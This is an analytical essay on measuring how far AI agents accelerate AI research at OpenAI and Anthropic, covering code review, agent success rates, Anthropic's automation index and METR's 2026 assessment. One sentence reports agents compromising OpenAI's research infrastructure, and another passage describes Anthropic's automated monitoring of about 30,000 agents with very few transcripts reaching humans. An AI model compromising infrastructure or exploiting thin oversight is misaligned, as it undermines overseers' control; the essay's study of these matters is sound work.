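No one can do 24 hours of work by hand in a day, so a growing number of such days suggests that AI is adding a lot. The first quarter contains only 101 days, too few for a good baseline, but the rise since the summer of 2025 is clear. The absolute level is less reliable. For the typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, and if the models overestimate by a factor of two, a day rated at 24 hours contains 12 hours of work, which is a long but ordinary day. Work is also counted on the day it is committed, even if the engineer spent a week thinking about it.

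Even if the estimates were perfect, the hours would be only an upper bound on the time saved, because they include work nobody would have done by hand. Codex is also a product, so the figures don't directly measure how quickly OpenAI's researchers answer questions.

METR used a similar method on work closer to research. It collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from January 2026 by seven of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each session, leaving out failed attempts and time spent setting up agents. METR divided this estimate by the time the staff member had spent, measured by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed a message. The resulting task speed-ups for the seven people ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times.

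METR regards these speed-ups as a soft upper bound for several reasons. The model usually estimated longer times than people did on the 34 samples METR used to compare them. When several staff members estimated their own speed-up for a few days, every estimate was below the calculated one. Staff also tend to do tasks they specialise in, so they would need less time by hand than a generic engineer. The measured time also leaves out some of the checking, because half an hour spent reading an agent's output without typing counts as zero.

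One staff member looked back at eight pull requests and judged that three and a half of them would never have happened without AI. Those made up about 47% of the estimated time the eight would have taken without AI. If that work had no value, a measured speed-up of 10 for this person would fall to about 5.

The transcripts also leave out the hours in which people didn't use Claude Code, so they probably overstate the speed-up over a whole day. The person with the largest speed-up ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Running agents in parallel may let some people get much more from them, or those people may be starting more tasks they don't really need, and METR can't tell which from a sample of seven.

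### The dispute over human code review

If people can't review code as fast as agents write it, a company can let agents do the reviewing, or it can accept less code.

In *The End of Code Review*, Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues for letting AI agents review code. He claims that agents can now serve every purpose of review at lower cost: they can find defects, enforce standards, pass on knowledge about the code and keep a team aware of changes. He cites estimates that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on reviews and often wait more than a day for comments. Studies at Microsoft found that human reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and rarely catch deep errors in logic.

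He thinks the worst arrangement is the usual compromise, in which agents write the code and people must approve all of it. The code looks plausible and the tests pass, so tired reviewers approve it without real scrutiny, and the process becomes slower but little safer. He proposes that an independent agent review each change, while people read a summary and step in when the agents are unsure or the risk is high. He would still require human approval for high-risk changes, new designs of a system's overall structure, and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible.

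The Harvard data support Monperrus's point that human review doesn't scale, but they count against the claim that it is a formality. Reviewers who approve whatever looks right would not send back nearly twice the share of requests. Monperrus offers no new experiment, and much of his evidence is about how well agents write code, which is a different skill from finding faults in it. His argument also depends on how agents compare with people at finding defects and whether agents tend to make the same mistakes, both of which he lists as questions for future research. Review by a second agent adds little if it misses the same kinds of mistakes as the agent that wrote the change.

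The programmer Armin Ronacher would rather slow the flow of code. In *The Final Bottleneck* (2026), he compares a project to a queue. If changes come in faster than people can deal with them, the backlog grows without limit, changes go out of date before anyone reads them, and their authors lose interest. He points to OpenClaw, an open-source project with more than 2,500 open pull requests. Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't trust, and sometimes stops accepting them for a while. According to Scientific American, some open-source projects have reported more low-quality submissions made with AI, which take up their core developers' time.

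Ronacher agrees that machines should review what machines write. But he argues that a machine can't be held responsible for the result, so as long as society expects a person to answer for software, that person has to understand it. Faster or more accurate agents don't remove this limit. He says he was the bottleneck before AI too, and that he doesn't know how the work should be organised if the pace keeps rising.

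The disagreement is therefore partly about the purpose of code review. If the purpose is to find defects, researchers could settle the disagreement by planting known errors in a few hundred changes and comparing what agents and people catch, alone and together. No detection rate would settle it if the purpose is to make sure that someone is accountable for the code. Monperrus partly concedes this by making an exception for regulated code. A project that throttles submissions by closing them unread will also lose some good ones.

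Osmani (2026) takes a position between the two in *Agentic Code Review*, arguing that how much review code needs depends on who relies on it. He says a solo developer with no users faces a different problem from a team that maintains a ten-year-old application.

### From commercial software to research code

Osmani's distinction also applies within AI research. The program that sorts texts by difficulty has one user, who may delete it next week. She can run it without waiting days for a colleague to review it, and it never needs a release. For code like this, the delays that Chen and Stratton measured should be much shorter or absent, so more of the gain in coding speed should speed up the experiment. A change to training software that a whole company shares is more like commercial code. A mistake could spoil other people's results or waste an expensive run, so review probably delays such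 a change much as it delays commercial code.

Researchers who skip the code review still need to check the work. A serious fault in an app makes it crash or its users complain, but if the sorting program drops some of the hardest texts, it still runs to the end and reports a 1% improvement. The researcher then has to find the fault by questioning the result, which may take longer than reading the code would have. Human effort moves from reviewing pull requests to interpreting results, where none of these records would capture it.

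The steps after coding also differ between research and software. A researcher's product is a finding that changes what somebody does next, and GitHub data don't include such findings. Some steps between code and finding need machines more than people, and releasing software involves no equivalent wait for compute. The 0.25 estimate therefore can't simply replace the unknown elasticity for AI research. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not hold outside software. The estimates also exclude companies' internal code, which includes most of the code at AI labs.

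The model's reasoning applies to other kinds of work better than its number does. Demirer and colleagues suggest that it extends to creative work, where AI can propose many designs but a person has to judge and choose among them. If that is right, a tool that writes research code 8 times faster could matter less than one that makes choosing and interpreting 1.5 times faster, because fewer human steps come afterward to limit the second gain.

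AI companies could test what limits the speed of research with records they mostly already have. For each project, they could log when someone chose the question, when the code first ran, when the results came in, and when the team decided what to do about them. If agents cut the time to working code from two weeks to one day and the time from results to decision stayed at three weeks, people would be the main limit. If most of the delay fell between the working code and the results, the main limit would be the computers.

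## What OpenAI and Anthropic measure in their own research

OpenAI and Anthropic hold records that could show what limits AI research, and in September 2026 both began to publish figures from those records. The figures cover how often agents complete the tasks researchers give them, how much of the research AI leads, and how much code AI writes. These all measure how much work AI does, which can grow much faster than research progress.

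OpenAI announced in its September account that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this number measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach still adds a full workday to the count.

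Usage kept growing. In August the median researcher used just over $600 worth of agent work a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. By October the median was $2,400, and the top tenth of researchers by usage each used at least $23,000 worth a day.

### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

To estimate what this work achieves, OpenAI has an AI system review records of tasks that researchers gave to agents, classify each task as a success or a failure, and note whether a person had to step in. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed for them and leaves out those with uncertain outcomes.

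Leaving those out probably makes the results look better than they would for research as a whole. For example, if the researcher with the easy and hard texts asks an agent to write the sorting program, the records will probably show whether it worked. But if she asks why sorting led to a 1% improvement, it may take months to find out whether the agent's answer was right.

OpenAI's second account, from November, compares agents' performance in March and October 2026. In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March. Their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

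An agent can save time even if it fails more than half the time. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and the researcher spends half an hour instructing an agent and checking its work. If she does the task herself whenever the agent fails, she needs 2.8 hours on average at March's success rate and 2.1 at October's, so the task speed-up rises from 1.07 to 1.42. In practice she can often correct a failed attempt instead of starting again. In the September data, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

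Success varies widely between kinds of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and other press reports give these rates:

| Kind of work | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
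| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments in which models train or take tests | 29% |
| Code for running finished models and serving them to users | 25% |

Agents do better at analysis than at several kinds of engineering, although a researcher had already decided which analyses to ask for. A high rate is also weak evidence that the work is valuable, since watching a training run may take a person hours without requiring much thought.

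OpenAI warns that part of the rise since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If agents always completed 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, raising monitoring's share of these tasks from 10% to 40% would lift the overall success rate from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's September data suggest that a shift of this kind took place. Agents' work grew in every category between January and August, but monitoring and technical help, which have the highest success rates, were among the categories that grew notably. Changes in delegation could also lower the success rate, if researchers who trust agents more give them harder tasks.

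### Whether reliable tasks are getting longer

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam drew a sceptical conclusion from the September data. He noted that only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes needed no human help when agents did them. He estimated that agents could complete 80% of tasks about 15 minutes long. The July figure was similar to the one for January to July as a whole, so he saw no sign that the tasks agents could do reliably were getting longer.

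He contrasted this with METR's benchmark of software tasks, on which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take people about three hours. Fully automated research would require AI to complete many tasks in a row, over projects that take people weeks or months. Naam also estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues found a much smaller shortfall, 9% against a threshold of 15%.

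The November figures show clear progress on longer tasks, but they don't refute Naam's point about reliability. His follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% length at 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine for Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for tasks that may have been ambiguous or impossible and failures that may have come from faulty tools. Naam accepts that the length grew between June and October, though much more slowly than prominent forecasts implied. OpenAI changed its method in the meantime, so the increase from his earlier 15 minutes to 16 does not measure growth.

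A rough calculation shows how both accounts can be right. It assumes that the odds of success fall by the same factor each time task length doubles, and that a typical task in the two-to-four-hour group takes 2.8 hours. The success rates for the two groups then imply the task lengths at which agents would succeed 50% and 80% of the time.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
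| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the task length at which agents succeed 50% of the time grew 2.6 times, while the length at which they succeed 80% of the time hardly changed. The last row is the least certain because it extends the trend to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the data, and a change in the mix of tasks would affect every row. But agents could plausibly have become much better at long tasks while still failing too often at short ones.

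Which length matters depends on how researchers use agents. If a person checks every result anyway, agents that complete twice as many long tasks are very useful. If agents have to work through a chain of steps alone, reliability matters more. When each of ten steps succeeds 80% of the time, all ten succeed only 11% of the time, unless the agents notice and repair their own mistakes.

Naam's comparison with METR's benchmark is weaker. METR's task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a specialist, a three-hour task on METR's benchmark could count as an 18-minute task at OpenAI. Naam acknowledges this but argues that a factor of ten can't explain the gap, which he now puts at 33-fold. That larger figure relies on projecting METR's results to newer models from their scores on a capabilities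 index, so the projection may account for some of the gap.

### What people still do at OpenAI

For the November account, OpenAI asked researchers where the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same day as the account, had come from. Researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra's pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data, credited people with every core idea they named. AI models had helped implement those ideas.

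For the second model, some pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, Infobae reports. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said that the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. But researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. These accounts rely on memory, and people may give themselves too much credit, but they suggest that agents had begun to contribute ideas in at least one area.

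Researchers also said they were still better than agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One doubted that people's advantage in choosing ideas would last long. Agents were also weak at planning experiments, and their work could look finished but contain errors that took people considerable effort to correct. Some researchers called such work "AI slop" and said it needed close review before anyone scaled it up.

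Agents do relieve people of other work. Researchers can now try out an experimental tool in a day instead of several. Fewer people come to the sessions where OpenAI's teams help colleagues fix broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them to improve other systems instead. This saves time for both the people who need help and those who used to give it.

Some of the remaining human work exists because agents have become more capable. Documented contributions to safety and alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, grew by 77% between January and September. In absolute terms, this was the largest increase of any research category. OpenAI hired more people for this work and moved existing staff to it.

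OpenAI also slowed some research on purpose. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service used for training, then restored it with more restrictions. In August, it restricted work on Astra because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The next week, the computing power allocated to experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

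OpenAI tracks its research results with its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's measure of frontier progress has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Meanwhile, the amount of agent work per researcher grew elevenfold between May and October.

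This comparison can't show how much agents contributed, because the two indexes may not match exactly, compute has also grown, and the research from these months may not yet have led to a finished model. But OpenAI does not expect progress to rise as fast as its counts of code and experiments. Its researchers also said what they would trade to keep their agents, and their answers imply a gain far smaller than the growth in usage.

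### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels. At AL3, AI collaborates and may do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without a person.

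Claude led 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning that Claude either led it or collaborated under close direction. Collaboration under close direction therefore made up the largest share, roughly 64%. Anthropic says Claude was not fully autonomous in any measured area.

To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, messages and other documents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, of which 378 are the most specific. Claude then investigated how staff do each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

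Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The line between collaborating and leading is a matter of judgement. If a stricter rater moved a third of the led work down one level, the 26% would fall to about 17%. The rater's strictness is a much weaker explanation for the increase since February, as long as the rater applied the same standard to both months. However, a list of tasks from July may leave out work that people did in February but had stopped doing by July.

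People directly inspect very little of what these agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, but only about 50 reach a person. These checks look for dangerous behaviour. Researchers still spend time checking whether an agent's research results are correct.

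Anthropic also reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code its engineers merge. Even if that share reached 100%, someone would still have to decide what the code should do and find out whether the resulting model was better. *The AI Folks Don’t Seem to Understand Intelligence*, a News India Times article sceptical of forecasts of runaway progress, repeats the 80% figure and describes a common fear that AI would be building its own successors once the share reached 100%.

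The share doesn't show how much human coding AI has replaced, either. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day by hand and an agent adds 400 that nobody would otherwise have written, AI writes 80% of the code without saving the engineer any time. Anthropic's other figure suggests that AI has replaced some human coding and also added new code. If total code per person has risen eightfold, people write 1.6 times as much by hand as before if their share is a fifth, or 0.4 times as much if it is a twentieth.

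### How AI can do most tasks without a large speedup

Suppose the project on easy and hard texts has ten tasks. Nine of them, such as writing the sorting program and drawing the charts, take four hours each by hand. The tenth, working out whether the 1% improvement is real and what to do next, takes 24 hours. The whole project takes 60 hours.

An agent now does the nine shorter tasks, and the researcher spends 15 minutes on each to give instructions and check the result. The project takes her 26.25 hours, which is only 2.3 times faster, although AI does 90% of the tasks. Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 2.5, however little supervision the agent needs. If the agent produces so many extra results that the last task grows from 24 hours to 36, the speedup falls to 1.6.

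Anthropic's index can be read in the same way if its percentages are treated as shares of the time people would spend without AI, and the mix of work is assumed to stay the same. Even if people needed no time for the 26% that Claude leads, that alone would make the work only 1.35 times faster. The 64% on which Claude collaborates could have a larger effect.

| Speed-up on work where Claude collaborates | Speed-up on all the work |
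|---|---|
| None | 1.35 |
| 1.25 times | 1.6 |
| 2 times | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 3.8 |

These are task speed-ups, and they are higher than the index alone justifies because they assume that led work takes people no time. They show that the same 26% is compatible with a small or a large gain. To tell which is closer, Anthropic would have to combine the index with records of how long people spend on each level of work. Waiting for compute could still make the overall research speed-up lower than the task speed-up. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is based on other evidence.

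A speedup that is small at first can become large later. If AI also takes over the last task, which takes 24 hours, and the researcher needs only an hour to review its answer, the project takes 3.25 hours instead of 26.25. The share of tasks AI does rises only from 90% to 100%, but the work becomes about 8 times faster. Judgement and checking are the hardest tasks to hand over, so an automation index could rise for a long time while research speeds up modestly, with a very large speedup only near the end.

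### What outsiders cannot check

Both companies sell the agents whose work they measure, so high figures help to advertise their products. They also have reasons to stress how much people still do, because customers and governments may worry about research that nobody controls. Evidence of rapid automation also makes their policy proposals seem more urgent. OpenAI wants AI companies to be required to publicly track progress towards recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a coordinated slowdown.

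OpenAI also judged for itself whether it had reached its publicly announced goal of building an AI research intern. Its definition includes some tasks that would take a person a few days, but sets no required success rate. In October, agents completed only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. An outsider could reasonably accept or reject the claim, depending on how often they think an intern has to succeed.

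Outsiders can't examine the task records behind the success rates and the index, because the records contain confidential research. So they can't classify the same tasks themselves to check whether the AI raters were too generous, or follow a fixed set of tasks from March to October. They also can't see which measurements a company made and decided not to publish. Naam criticises Anthropic in particular for releasing less detailed data than OpenAI.

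Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators could draw a new sample of tasks and have people rate the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. They could also ask how many hours researchers spent on those tasks, since the index doesn't include hours.

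## METR's assessment of Anthropic and the dispute over the cause

METR staff spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In an assessment published on 5 November, they concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. They based the first conclusion mainly on test scores and the second largely on evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version.

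### What METR had access to

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, says the company started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. METR's list of what it could see, which Mowshowitz reproduces, includes test scores of unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic and data efficiency, the computing power used for training, staff numbers, and spending on agents. Anthropic also shared its own analysis of which employees had contributed to which advances. METR interviewed about 15 key employees on topics agreed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive subjects.

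METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who, it believes, know more than anyone else at the company about measuring this acceleration. They met METR often, collected data and did some of the analysis. METR could hardly have made sense of so much material in 11 weeks without their help, but their involvement also meant that Anthropic helped to interpret its own records. Anthropic refused a few of METR's requests for data. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to the company's internal systems and unreleased models.

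ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Under METR's agreement with Anthropic, the company could remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything important.

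### From test scores to a rate of progress

METR's main measure is Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. The index links easy benchmarks to harder ones, so scores on it can keep rising after models reach the top score on the older tests. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

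The models now gain as many points in a year as they used to gain in two, which doesn't mean that they became twice as capable. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani, quotes METR as comparing the past year's gain with the gain from October 2023 to October 2025.

The estimate depends partly on three models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a public model. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models, according to Infobae.

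Mowshowitz explains that the unreleased models matter because the public models alone could support the view that Claude Mythos was a single large jump and that progress was otherwise as fast as before. If Mythos added 9 points at once and the models gained another 10 over the year at the old pace, the total would be 19 points, the same as if the pace had nearly doubled. After Mythos, the models should gain 10 points a year if the old pace still holds, or 19 if the pace has nearly doubled. The newest models' high scores favour the faster pace, but they cover only a few months, and a second jump could produce similar scores.

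### How far the estimate can move

Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration to explain.

The drop to 1.4 may mean that Anthropic sped up more than its competitors, or that its earlier pace is a poor baseline. METR acknowledges that the company's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In the example above, if a normal pace had been 13.6 points a year instead of 10, 19 points a year would be only a 1.4-fold acceleration. A company that starts behind its rivals can also improve quickly for a while by adopting methods that others have shown to work.

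After weighing all the evidence, METR estimated that research had accelerated by a factor of about 2, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also allows for the chance that the index or the baseline is misleading. The people who worked on the assessment disagreed, but most settled on a doubling.

Several of them had changed their minds. METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power. Some other input would have to grow a great deal to make it happen. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR was surprised. A sceptic's change of mind after seeing internal data is better evidence than an enthusiast's continued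 belief, but outsiders can't tell which data persuaded the sceptics here.

METR also limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. The index consists mostly of such tasks, and AI companies can train models directly on them. A model could therefore gain many points without getting better at telling whether a 1% improvement from easy texts is real. METR is unsure how far the acceleration carries over to broader and vaguer work. It adds that its estimate could be too low, because the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

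### Why METR gives AI most of the credit

The computing power used for training has grown for years, so it could explain the acceleration in progress only if it had started growing faster. METR saw Anthropic's figures and is confident that faster growth did not cause the acceleration.

Rough figures for the whole industry suggest that training compute would have to grow about 20-fold a year, instead of threefold, to produce a 1.9-fold acceleration by itself. METR could hardly have overlooked growth that fast. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year, and each 2.7-fold increase in compute has been worth about 6.5 points. If training compute triples every year, it provides about 7 of the 14 points, and better algorithms provide the other 7. A 1.9-fold acceleration would raise the total to almost 27 points, so compute would have to provide almost 20 if algorithms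 still provided 7.

METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode on recursive self-improvement, Rodriguez says that a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or one big discovery could have started the acceleration, but that the effect of each should have faded by now. METR thinks such causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's part has grown since.

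If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, 80% of the increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. Under Greenblatt's rule, with research compute unchanged, this requires a researcher uplift of about 2.7. Kwa's central estimate, based on merged code from the spring, was 2.5. The two figures come from different data, so their closeness is some evidence for both, although AI tools improved between the spring and October and the uplift should have grown.

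The argument by elimination has a weakness, because the effect of any cause METR didn't think of is attributed to AI. Anthropic's researchers may have become better organised, for example, or better at choosing projects. METR lists such non-AI causes among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. But Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80%, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed them.

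### The objection from research compute

The economist Karthik Tadepalli disputes the 80%. He argues that growth in research compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

METR's confident statement is about training compute, but a company could expand its research compute much faster than before while its training compute grew at the old rate. Then the researcher with thirty ideas could test six instead of three and would make faster progress even if her agents had not improved.

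Greenblatt's rule shows roughly how much extra compute it would take for the objection to hold. Under the rule, doubling research compute makes progress 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast. To reach an acceleration of 1.9, labour would have to contribute a further factor of 1.39, which requires a researcher uplift of only 1.8. Labour and compute would then each account for about half of the acceleration. If compute had more than doubled, AI's share would be below half.

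That condition is harder to meet than it may look. Kwa notes that compute triples every year, but it was also growing quickly before October 2025, and only growth beyond that earlier trend can explain an acceleration. If tripling compute had made progress 1.64 times faster each year, the pace would have more than doubled between March 2024 and October 2025, yet METR treats this period as one of steady progress. Research probably got harder at about the same rate as compute grew, so much of the growth was needed just to maintain the pace.

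So if research compute used to triple each year, it must have grown about sixfold in the year to October 2026 for Tadepalli's argument to hold. Anthropic may have had the money for this, since Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts its revenue growth at about tenfold a year. But that growth also means many more customers, and serving them takes the same kinds of chips. Anthropic knows how fast its research compute grew, and METR probably had some idea, because it examined experiment compute as a possible bottleneck.

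Part of the disagreement could also be about how to divide the credit. Suppose AI and additional compute each made research 1.38 times faster, for a combined speedup of 1.9 times. Their contributions are equal, so AI's share is half if the credit is simply split between them. But without AI the pace would have been 1.38 instead of 1.9, so 58% of the acceleration would have disappeared. The same is true of compute. One person could therefore say that AI caused most of the acceleration, and another that it caused half, without disagreeing about any fact. This narrows the gap between 80% and less than half but can't explain all of it.

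Agents complicate the division further because they also run on computing power. A company that buys chips to run more agents is adding both compute and AI labour. Counting those chips as research compute gives AI less of the credit than counting them as part of the agents.

### Comparing the measured pace with staff estimates

If the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October were true researcher uplift, then by Greenblatt's rule progress would be 3.9 times faster with research compute unchanged. METR measured progress as 1.9 times faster, which by the same rule would require only about 3.2 times the labour.

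This simple comparison makes the staff's figure almost four times too high, but it assumes that all of the progress comes from research. The index also rises because each new model gets more training compute, and that part of the rise did not speed up. On the industry figures above, research provides about half of the yearly gain, so the research half must become 2.8 times as large for the total to become 1.9 times as large, and this takes far more labour.

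| Source of the earlier progress | Researcher uplift needed for a pace of 1.9 (range for 1.5 to 2.8) | Pace with an uplift of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| All from research | 3.2 (2.1 to 6.5) | 3.9 |
| Half from research, half from training compute | 6.5 (3.5 to 16) | 2.5 |

The range in the second row includes an uplift of 12, so the index can't rule out the staff's figure, though the best estimate is only about half as high. The second row also makes Tadepalli's argument harder to support, because research compute would have to be about three times its old trend, instead of twice, to account for half of the faster research.

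The figures are easiest to reconcile if staff were reporting speed instead of value. In the Cobb-Douglas example, a speed-up of 12 corresponds to a value uplift of 4.8, which is between 3.2 and 6.5.

The two figures also cover different periods and people. The 12 describes October, when the newest model was available, and only the staff who used it. The 1.9 describes the whole company's progress over a year, most of which people spent working with weaker models. A model that finishes training in October is built partly on research from months earlier, so if the staff's figure is right for October, the full effect of that gain would appear only in later models.

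They also use different baselines. Staff compared their pace with what it would be without AI, while METR compared the company's pace with a period when AI already helped a little. If uplift in that period was 1.3, the figure METR's survey respondents remembered for March 2025, the 3.2 in the table becomes 4.2 compared with no AI, and the 6.5 becomes 8.5. All of these corrections narrow the gap between the measured pace and the polls. Faster growth in research compute would widen it, because researchers would then need less uplift to produce the same progress.

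### What an absence of bottlenecks can mean

METR considered limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. Many readers took this as the most alarming part of the assessment, since it suggests that the acceleration could continue, but METR says it is not confident in the conclusion. Its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed information arrived, so the data that Anthropic refused to share might have changed it again.

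Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version. He reads METR as hinting that the unpublished case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. He may be right, but METR also writes that much of the unpublished evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it. An outsider who read everything might therefore end up less certain than METR, in either direction.

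The conclusion also leaves open whether people limit how much research speeds up. METR's list of obstacles covers algorithms, computers and data, but not the time people need to choose questions and interpret results. A bottleneck can keep progress from getting faster without stopping it. If human judgement limited the overall research speed-up to a factor of 2, Anthropic could go on improving its models at twice the old pace for years without meeting any of the obstacles on the list.

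As METR understands it, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training without human direction. Most of the acceleration comes from AI that assists researchers, though Anthropic's staff described "signs of life", early hints that more independent contributions could come soon. If METR is right about the cause, a company can double its pace while people still direct the research. In that case, the need for human judgement did not keep the gain below 2x, but it could still keep it below 3x or 4x.

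Anthropic defends the redactions. McCandlish accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that an exact account of what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. This is a reasonable argument for hiding methods, but a weaker one for hiding quantities such as the growth rate of research compute, which reveal little about how to build a better model. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial interest in what became known. Mowshowitz agrees with the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress should demand the full text, which is about 100 pages long.

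### Anthropic's own statements

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this point.

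METR reviewed both the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to ETV Bharat, METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

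In May, METR criticised only the evidence behind Anthropic's February report, but in November it disputed what Anthropic had said about its own pace.

Anthropic's later figures are closer to METR's. According to Mowshowitz, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. The Haiku card gave 1.7, and METR then estimated 1.9. The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 does not show that progress sped up further during the autumn, because the first figure is a minimum, METR added newer models, and the uncertainty in METR's estimate is much larger than the differences between the three figures.

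Whether Anthropic has crossed its line depends on whether the line refers to the total acceleration or only the part that AI causes. The total, estimated at 1.9, is just below a doubling, with a confidence interval that extends well to either side, so by that measure the company is roughly at the line. If only AI's part counts, METR's 80% share gives about 1.7, which is short of the line, and the figure would be 1.45 or lower if Tadepalli is right. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment together with Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The dispute over the cause therefore affects which precautions Anthropic should already have in place.

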